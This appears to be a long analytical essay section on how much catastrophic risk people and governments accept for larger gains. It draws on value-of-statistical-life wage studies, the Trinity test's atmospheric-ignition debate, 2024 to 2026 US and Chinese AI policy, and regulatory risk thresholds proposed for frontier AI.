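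Experimenters can offer a prize worth months of income, but for ethical reasons they can't expose anyone to a loss comparable to a catastrophe. Binswanger, for example, designed his gambles so that the worst result was to gain nothing, because he thought it wrong to let poor villagers lose their own money.

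## Field data and surveys: risk accepted as incomes and benefits rise

Experimenters can't ask people to risk death for a larger prize, but employers do when they hire for dangerous jobs. Miners and roofers often earn more than people with similar skills in safer work, and the difference shows how much extra pay workers want for a small added chance of dying. Economists have measured this difference in countries and decades with very different incomes, so their results can test the premise behind Jones's growth models that people accept less risk as they get richer.

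### How wages put a price on risk

The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total that a group of people want in return for a risk that will kill one of them on average. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $960 in pay. On average, one of them will die each year, and together they receive $9.6 million, which is the VSL. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) uses this figure for the United States, and it is close to the $10 million that Jones uses to calculate his value of a year of life.

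Economists estimate the extra pay for dangerous work by comparing wages across industries with different death rates, holding education, age and other characteristics constant. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) found that, in one set of American data for 1980, each additional death per million hours worked went with $5.66 more in hourly pay, in 1990 dollars. Over a million hours, that is $5.66 million in extra pay for one additional death on average. The figure fell to about $4.2 million after accounting for non-fatal injuries, because part of the extra pay compensates for those.

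The method assumes that workers know the dangers and can choose between jobs, and it can mislead even when they do. The people who mind danger least take the dangerous jobs, so their wages understate what everyone else would want for the same risk. Skilled workers may give up some pay for a safer job, and researchers who can't observe skill will then underestimate the extra pay for danger. Researchers and journals also tend to leave out low or negative estimates, which raises the published average.

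### A test of the growth models

The growth models depend on how the value of a statistical life (VSL) changes with income. Economists express this as an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent.

Jones measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of consumption, so its value in dollars is v × c, where c is yearly consumption. When c rises by 1 percent, v × c rises by 1 percent plus whatever percentage v rises. His utility function gives

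v = ū × c^(γ − 1) − 1/(γ − 1),

where ū is a constant that sets how good life is. From this formula, a 1 percent rise in c raises v by (γ − 1) + 1/v percent. Adding the two effects gives

income elasticity = γ + 1/v.

With v at 6, as in the United States, the elasticity should be about 1.2 if gamma is 1 (log utility), 1.7 if gamma is 1.5 and 2.2 if gamma is 2. If consumption rises in proportion to income, subtracting 0.17 from a measured elasticity gives an estimate of gamma.

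A richer society should accept more risk for the same growth if the elasticity is below 1, and less if it is above 1, because the value of a year of life then rises faster than income. At exactly 1, a year of life is worth the same number of years' consumption to rich and poor, so past gains make no difference. Above 1.17, gamma is greater than 1 and utility has a ceiling, so even an infinite prize justifies only a limited risk.

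### What economists have measured

Viscusi and Masterman pooled 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 studies of wages. After correcting for publication bias, they found an income elasticity of about 0.5 in the United States and 1.1 in other countries. Viscusi and Aldy (2002), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, had earlier estimated it at 0.5 to 0.6. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found similar elasticities using surveys that ask people directly what they would pay for a lower risk of death, about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

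The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a 2025 chapter, is a larger and newer analysis of 3,870 estimates from 49 countries, taken from both wage studies and surveys. Its comparisons across countries give an income elasticity of 1.0 to 1.1. A companion chapter, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to use 1, and to check their results with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the rest.

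Costa and Kahn got a much higher income elasticity by following one country over time. They ran the same wage comparison on five American censuses from 1940 to 1980. The VSL rose from about $1 million to between $4 million and $5 million, faster than national income per person. The elasticity was 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation. They also cite a study of Taiwan from 1982 to 1997 that found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.5.

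The next table shows the value of gamma implied by each elasticity. The last two columns show the highest extinction risk a society should accept under Jones's one-gamble model, with his other settings unchanged.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied gamma | Highest risk for 10% growth | Highest risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Viscusi and Masterman | 0.52 | 0.35 | Any short of certainty | Any short of certainty |
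| Value recommended by the OECD | 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% | Any short of certainty |
| Other countries, Viscusi and Masterman | 1.1 | 0.93 | 48% | Any short of certainty |
| United States over time, Costa and Kahn, lower estimate | 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% | 25% |
| United States over time, Costa and Kahn, higher estimate | 1.7 | 1.53 | 10% | 16% |
| Taiwan over time, highest estimate | 2.5 | 2.33 | 3.4% | 4.8% |

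In the first row, 10 percent growth forever has infinite value because the value of consumption grows faster than the planner discounts it. Few people would accept that conclusion, which comes from applying a pattern among American workers to incomes thousands of times higher than anyone has had.

### Why the estimates disagree

Comparisons over time also capture other changes that happened as incomes rose. Between 1940 and 1980, the yearly death rate of Americans aged 65 fell from 3 to 2 percent, and retirement probably became more enjoyable. Both changes give a young worker more to lose, so they raise the VSL even if income stays the same. Costa and Kahn calculate their elasticity as if income caused the whole rise, which would make gamma look too high. They also have only five data points, and the government changed how it collected injury data in the 1970s. Leaving out 1980 lowers their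 estimates to 1.3 and 1.6.

They think other biases work in the opposite direction, and regard their trend as a lower bound. For example, by 1980 workers received more of their pay as benefits and better compensation for accidents, so the extra wage for dangerous work understated the compensation they wanted for the risk.

Comparisons of people at a single point in time have different problems. High earners can usually find safe work, so the few who take dangerous jobs may be unusually tolerant of risk, which would make the VSL seem to rise more slowly with income than it does. Viscusi and Masterman's regressions also compare estimates within the same study, so their figures mostly reflect differences between groups of workers in one country. Viscusi and Masterman nevertheless use these figures to estimate the VSL in 189 countries from the American one.

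The OECD analysis can also follow countries over time, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. The elasticity is 1.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, and only 40 percent of the data can contribute to it. The OECD also found that, at a given income, newer studies report lower VSLs than older ones. Better methods may explain the decline, but it makes the steep rise in Costa and Kahn's data harder to generalise.

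Very poor countries show that neither a very low nor a very high elasticity can hold everywhere. The average low-income country in Viscusi and Masterman's calculations has an income of about $620 a person. An elasticity of 0.52 gives a VSL there of $931,000, or 1,500 years of income. An elasticity of 1 gives $107,000, and an elasticity of 2 gives about $1,000, less than two years' income. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, likewise call the 0.4 to 0.6 that American regulators use nonsensical when applied to much poorer populations.

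Jones's own formula has a similar difficulty. If gamma is 2, it gives a year of life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of today's American average. A large part of humanity lives on less and plainly prefers to go on living. If gamma is 1.5, the cutoff is $2,500, which is still too high. Under log utility, it is about $100.

The wage data give little support to the idea that curvature is low for poor people and high for rich ones. Someone could use that idea to defend a gamma of 2 by arguing that only the rich matter for a decision about AI. But Viscusi and Masterman found the opposite pattern, with an income elasticity of 2.6 among the lowest VSL estimates and only 0.35 among the highest. They warn that something other than income could explain it.

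The evidence fits a gamma between about 0.8 and 1.5 better than a gamma of 2 or more. That range includes the 1.5 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, but the low cutoffs Jones gets at gamma 2 and 3 require the value of life to rise more steeply with income than most studies find. Estimates from saving and investment give higher values, so a single gamma may not describe both those choices and choices about risks to life. The range is also too wide to guide a decision, since in Jones's model it allows anything from a 10 percent risk of extinction to near-certain extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth.

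### Spending on health

Health spending is another way to check whether richer people value survival more. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones argue that the growing share of resources Americans had devoted to health over half a century was a rational response to rising incomes. In their model, health spending rises by much more than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income.

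The reasoning is the same as in the growth models, where consumption matters less and survival more as people get richer. *Counterpoint*, on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, compares an extra year of life with a third car or another television.

A person should spend on health until the last dollar does as much good by lengthening life as it would through consumption. If medicine stays equally effective, the share of income spent on health then rises only if the value of a year of life grows faster than income, meaning that its income elasticity is above 1. The rising share in the United States is therefore consistent with the higher estimates in the table.

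The growing share of spending that goes to health is weak evidence for these preferences, because other forces could have produced the same trend. Doctors can now treat conditions they once couldn't, the population has aged, and insured patients don't see much of the cost of their care. Many economists think Americans spend too much on health care. Hall and Jones show that a growing health share can be sensible, but not that preferences caused it.

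The health data also measure how much people will pay to reduce a risk, not how much risk they will take for a larger gain. Growiec and Prettner found that, under log utility, a planner who expects a bigger prize will pay more to reduce risk and also take more risk to win the prize.

### Risk against benefit

An older approach compares the risks of different activities with their benefits. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr looked for the balance between the two that American society had reached by trial and error in activities such as flying, driving, hunting and using electricity. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what the average participant spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one by what it added to a person's income.

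Starr concluded that the risk people accept is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones.

Under the cube rule, accepted risk rises much faster with benefits than in the usual reading of the wage data, in which workers accept about twice the extra risk for twice the extra pay. Starr drew the rule partly from accident rates and wages in mining, where differences in skill, unions and location also affect pay, so it is better treated as a rough pattern than as a law that would hold for a trillion-dollar prize.

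The main objection to Starr's method is that people may bear a risk without finding it acceptable. They may not know how dangerous an activity is, or may have no affordable alternative. If the risk is involuntary, they may lack the power to stop it. The method treats past outcomes as evidence of what society wants, so it would count a hazard as accepted even if a company had hidden it for decades.

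Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people what they thought. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the benefits and current risks of 30 activities and technologies. They also said how much safer each should be, or how much riskier it could acceptably be.

The participants thought most current risks were too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits. When they adjusted each risk to an acceptable level, they tended to allow more risk for more beneficial activities. So they wanted the kind of trade Starr described, but they didn't think society had achieved it. The acceptable level also depended on qualities such as how familiar a risk was, whether people could control it and whether it could kill many people at once.

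Powerful AI would rate poorly on most of those qualities because it is new, hard for the public to control and possibly catastrophic. Fischhoff's results therefore suggest that a larger prize would raise the risk people consider acceptable, but from a low starting point. However, the respondents were members of a civic organisation in the 1970s, hardly a representative sample, and none of the 30 items they rated threatened everyone on Earth.

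### Asking about AI

The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent mentioned earlier are researchers' estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, not of how much risk they would accept. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent might accept a 20 percent risk for a cure for ageing, or might refuse any risk above one in a million.

To test whether the size of the benefit matters, a survey has to offer different groups different benefits and ask each group for the highest risk it would accept. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse, even for the prospect of living to 1,000, but his guess covers only one large benefit. A survey would also need answers for a small benefit to show whether people were weighing the benefit against the risk or applying a fixed limit.

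Answers to hypothetical questions may also stay the same when the stakes change, as they did in Holt and Laury's experiments. A survey in which every respondent gives the same answer whatever the benefit would therefore be weak evidence that risk tolerance is fixed.

Income does affect people's answers in surveys about small risks of death. The OECD analysed surveys and market data separately and found a higher income elasticity in the surveys (1.3 to 1.45) than in the market data (0.7 to 1.35). But respondents were mostly considering everyday dangers such as traffic or pollution, which they have some experience of weighing against money.

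### From job risks to extinction

The risks in wage studies are around one in ten thousand a year, about a thousand times smaller than the extinction risks in the growth models. Scaling up the wage premium in proportion to the risk gives absurd answers. If workers want $960 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they should want $960,000, about 17 times the average American income, to accept a 1 in 10 risk. Nobody earns such wages for a 10 percent chance of death, so there is no market data to check this against. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* makes a related criticism of the search for a single VSL, which is that the amount people will pay may depend on the size of the change in risk.

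The next table shows how much the extrapolation affects the permanent rise in consumption that would just compensate an average American for a one-time risk of death. Every column uses Jones's utility function with a year of life worth 6.

| One-time risk of death | Gamma 0.83 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 1.5 | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
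| 1 in 10 | 88% | 95% | 125% | 200% |
| 3 in 10 | 8.5 times as much consumption | 13 times as much | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

In the first row, everyone wants about $24 a year for 40 years, or $960 in total, whatever their gamma. Wage data cover risks of this size. They can be used to estimate fairly well how much people value life at today's income, but they provide almost no evidence of how people would respond to a large risk. They help estimate gamma only through comparisons of people with different incomes, which is why the disagreements over the elasticity matter so much.

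Wage data probably also overstate people's tolerance for danger. Employers need to attract only the workers who mind the risk least, and cautious workers can take other jobs. Nobody can avoid an extinction risk by changing jobs, so the preferences of cautious people count too. If the average person valued a year of life at 12 years of consumption instead of 6, and gamma were 1.5, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption would fall from about 17 to 10 percent.

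Like Bostrom's heart patient, a miner can refuse the danger, and one who accepts it gets the extra pay. But many of the people exposed to an AI developer's gamble might receive little of the prize. If Starr was roughly right about involuntary risks, a public that lets workers accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would want a limit closer to 1 in 10 million for a risk that others impose.

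## Government decisions: the Trinity test and national AI programmes

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Few people outside the project heard about this before 1959, so the public had no say in the risk. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Writers on AI sometimes cite the test as a case of a state risking humanity's survival to beat a rival. That is true only if the scientists thought the danger was real and accepted more of it because they feared the rival.

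### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The question came up at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California (*The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, 2023). Edward Teller was thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would heat light atoms until they fused and released far more energy. He wondered whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air.

*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe described what happened next. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the news to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and he thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton never saw the calculation and was still worried years later.

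A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. In the report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy produced with the energy lost. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that hit each other hard enough would react.

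"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" defines the safety factor as the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. A fusion reaction in the atmosphere dies out if this ratio is above 1, and the lowest value the paper reports is about 1.6. In a comment that John Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the temperature at which the ratio falls that low at many tens of billions of degrees, compared with tens of millions at the centre of the Sun.

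The bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air. The particles released by nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller hot region. Heating a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take all the energy from fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb therefore fell short by a factor of about 100 million.

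However, LA-602 dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test. On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein says the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar, but he has seen only references to an earlier report from 1943. LA-602 also ends less confidently than it begins. It concedes a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

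### The limit attributed to Compton

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan's account of the same interview gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as high.

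Bethe rejected any such figure. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. LA-602 supports him to the extent that it gives a ratio of losses to gains, and nobody can convert a safety factor of 1.6 into odds of three in a million without further assumptions. Philip Ball, who wrote the *Nautilus* article, also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. In the memoir, Compton's condition was a firm conclusion that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, and he gave no number.

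Some of Bethe's colleagues were less certain. According to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, quoted on the blog Future and Cosmos (2018), Enrico Fermi, the leading experimental physicist present, did not accept that ignition was impossible. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, but that the risks had been greater at Trinity because the scientists had extrapolated further from known facts. Wellerstein notes that Teller had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt, because doing so made his new confidence look better founded. Wellerstein also suspects that Bethe, tired of the subject by 1991, played down the concerns of 1945.

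At the test, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, another leader of the project, saw a longer and brighter flash than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

If Compton did set a limit, the chance of a mistake in the calculation mattered more than the calculated risk. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition given such an error. The overall risk would have been 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit, even if the calculation gave a risk of zero. Checking the physics again would have lowered this risk more than refining the estimate.

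### The German bomb and the decision to test

Ball writes that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press on because German scientists were probably building a bomb for Hitler. Fear of Germany clearly explains their hurry, but there is much less evidence that it led them to accept a greater risk of destroying the world. According to Buck, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

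That ranking is very different from the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, where a state regards subjugation as no better than extinction. Suppose Compton thought Germany had a 10 percent chance of winning the war if the United States gave up the bomb, and no chance if the United States had it. He would then have had to regard extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as a German victory to set his limit at three in a million. If he regarded it as only 100 times as bad, the break-even risk would have been 1 in 1,000. The reported limit was therefore much stricter than a strategic calculation would usually give.

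Germany surrendered in May 1945, about ten weeks before the test. If fear of a German bomb had raised the risk the Americans would accept, the surrender should have lowered it. But the war with Japan continued, and President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was nearly beaten and everyone knew Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, was one of the few who did.

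Rivalry can thus keep a project going after the rival has dropped out. But Trinity is weak evidence on whether tolerance for catastrophe rises with the size of the prize, because most of the scientists had decided that the bomb could not ignite the air. A risk of practically zero is worth taking for any prize better than the outcome of not going ahead. A more informative case would be a government that believed the risk was 1 in 1,000, went ahead while its enemy was fighting, and stopped when the enemy surrendered.

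Hitler's government considered the same danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might go on indefinitely, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a "glowing star". Ball, however, argues that Germany's effort was weak because of doubts that a bomb would be ready in time.

American scientists kept checking the risk of ignition after the war. Early in 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He found the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" very weak, though he mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the evidence was. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation, and the group got essentially the same answer.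 A 1979 study found that even a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as they do.

### American AI programmes

The Manhattan Project has become a model for AI policy. In its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

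The recommendation is explicit about both the prize and the race, but it sets no limit on risk. It doesn't discuss precautions, so it doesn't tell Congress to drop them for the sake of speed. By contrast, the wartime project had people working on whether success would destroy the world.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's more recent *Two Loops* (2026) makes the contest look less like a race for a single invention. It argues that China can gain an advantage by using openly available AI models throughout its factories and collecting the resulting data, even if the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. A lead built this way grows gradually, so it gives less reason to gamble than a winner-take-all prize.

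President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it, using the government's scientific data and supercomputers to train AI for research in fields such as biotechnology, energy and materials. Trump described a race for global technology dominance, which is a strategic prize. The programme's safeguards cover cybersecurity, classified data and user vetting, but none limits catastrophic risk. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, Genesis resembles the narrow scientific AI that Jones suggests as a safer option more than it resembles the Commission's race for AGI.

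Trump's public statements link rivalry to precautions more directly. InfoCom's *The US and China Agree on a Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026), a Greek report, says his priority in the AI race is beating China. Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Contact Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026), in Arabic, adds that he opposed new rules that could slow development, though he said the authorities could step in if needed. In late September 2026, CBS News quoted him as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In these statements he treats rivalry as a reason for fewer precautions, but he does not estimate the danger or say how great it would have to be to change his mind.

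### The dialogue with China

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments cited their rivalry as a reason to talk, because an accident in one country could look like an attack by the other.

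The announcement did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or which agencies would run it. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Such a threshold would apply only after an incident, so it would not limit the risks either country takes beforehand.

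The channel may also do little to slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each learns quickly when the other speeds up, and the same reasoning applies to states. But news of accidents reveals little about how fast the other side is developing new systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard in that kind of position may keep racing even if the leader pauses.

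*AI innovation*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's leaders have also followed a series of national plans to lead the world in inventing and adopting AI. It reports that Chinese open-source models grew from 1.2 to 30 percent of global AI use during 2025, as measured on one platform, OpenRouter. Chinese officials insist that people must keep control of advanced systems, but they have not published a probability of losing control that they would tolerate.

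Beijing described dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A government can promise human control of AI and still rush to develop it. Outsiders also know less about how Beijing makes decisions than about how Washington does.

| Programme or statement | Strategic prize | Limit on catastrophic risk | Rivalry as a reason for fewer precautions |
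|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Getting AGI in a race with China | None | Not stated, though it calls for speed |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Technological dominance and faster science | None | Not stated |
| Trump's statements, September 2026 | Prevailing over China | None | Implied |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | None | None | No, rivalry is a reason to talk |
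| Chinese national plans | Global leadership in AI | Human control, with no probability | Not stated |

### Developments in November 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the AI dialogue with China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Shared test methods could make development safer, unless both countries respond by speeding up.

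Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party AI safety caucus in the House, whose members want to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, proposed letting the government halt the release of "catastrophically risky" models. To use that power, officials would have to decide how much risk is catastrophic.

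Other precautions target China. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two Republican committee chairs called for a ban on Chinese AI models in federal systems. They also alleged that Chinese companies had copied American capabilities by training models on the outputs of American ones. If they are right, the copying supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about long leads.

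### What governments do about the risk

Official statements are weak evidence of how much risk a government will accept, partly because they serve other purposes, such as reassuring investors or warning a rival. US chip policy, for example, fits poorly with official talk of a decisive race. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

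A government that was sure the first superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware to build one. Either officials expect the winner's advantage to be smaller than the speeches suggest, or they gave more weight to other interests, such as Nvidia's sales. In November, however, the department tightened controls with a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

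The administration has also taken precautions, despite its language about brakes. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That same month, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public use until the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Critics warned that such improvised measures could undermine American leadership in AI. In the same month as these precautions, Trump also told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

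The federal review is voluntary, and the racing hurdle in Gan's model suggests that companies are most likely to cooperate when a review doesn't delay a release. By late July the White House had sent developers draft safety standards, but *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found no public version.

Any limit officials set may stay secret, because the June order also told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the most advanced models. LA-602 remained classified until 1973, and someone judging the American government's tolerance for risk in 1945 from its public statements would not have known that anyone had worried about igniting the atmosphere.

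## Written rules: fixed and benefit-weighted risk thresholds

Officials in Washington and Beijing have not published how much catastrophic risk from AI they would accept, if they have decided. Regulators of older dangerous industries do publish their limits, so an aircraft maker or reactor operator can find out how much danger it may impose on the public before it builds anything. Depending on the industry, a larger benefit, the cost of further precautions, or the risk that others already cause may loosen the limit.

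### How regulators limit risk in other industries

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reviewed these rules to see what AI companies and their regulators could learn from them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems. They found that earlier research had addressed the question for AI only in passing.

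American aviation uses a fixed threshold that does not depend on how much a flight is worth. The chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew a million hours a year at exactly this limit would have one such failure every thousand years on average.

British nuclear regulators treat a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The approach comes from a 1974 British law, and many industries now use it. Critics call it vague and say it makes firms too cautious.

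Under ALARP, a larger prize can't raise the ceiling on risk, but it can weaken the duty to reduce risk below that ceiling. Suppose a precaution would remove a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident costing £10 billion, making it worth £100,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the operator must take the precaution unless it costs more than £1 million a year. If the precaution requires closing the plant for a few days each year, its cost includes the lost revenue. An operator who would lose £2 million a year could therefore refuse, while one who would lose £200,000 would have to comply.

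Drug regulators weigh benefits directly, accepting side effects in a treatment for a deadly cancer that they would reject in a headache tablet. International shipping regulators estimated how much benefit aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, produced for each death, and applied the same ratio to ships. If aviation earned $1 billion for each death, for example, a class of ships that earned $5 billion would be allowed five deaths. Under this rule, permitted harm rises in proportion to the benefit, much less steeply than under Starr's cube rule.

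The shipping regulators used company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, because many of its benefits, such as basic scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue. Revenue can also overstate the benefit, since it includes what customers pay but not the harm to everyone else.

A marginal-risk clause compares the risk with a product to the risk without it. This makes sense for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, because a developer isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues say the increase in risk should be an absolute number, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that nobody has settled what to compare a new AI system with. If companies include the systems they expect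 their rivals to release in the comparison, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

Even the fixed limits vary widely. Many regulators limit the yearly risk to any one person to 1 in a million, mostly because they copied each other. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable risk ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the industry. These limits were never meant for extinction. If the loosest of them were lowered in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing all eight billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and no one can estimate the risk from an AI system nearly that precisely.

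### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They did not specify what the thresholds would measure. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds because they can test what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will harm.

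Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A risk model can connect the two by tracing the steps from a capability to the harm. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. If society accepts an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, an AI model may raise each group's chance to at most 2 in 100,000. The capability threshold is then the level of skill at which the AI model doubles a group's chance of success. This threshold is only as accurate as the guesses about the number of groups and their chances.

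For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them until estimates improve. They also think a company might keep a capability threshold after learning that it allows too much risk, because the capability is very useful. They expect companies to consider strategic matters too, such as whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Both considerations would loosen the limit as the prize grew.

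The total risk a rule allows depends on what each limit covers as well as on its size. US rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the old total of 90. AI companies usually have separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a company accepted a 0.5 percent risk in each, it would be accepting about 1.5 percent in total.

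Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to set a risk threshold. Regulators can base it on risks that people already accept, such as driving. They can use another industry as a benchmark, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. Or they can weigh costs and benefits systematically, which few have tried. Koessler and colleagues think the third method may be necessary because no other industry may offer benefits comparable to AI's. They add that greater benefits can justify a higher threshold, though there is no agreed way to compare a scientific advance with the harm from disinformation.

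They regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to choose. Companies now make the choice implicitly each time they release a model. A regulator could consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did, or protect particular groups. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

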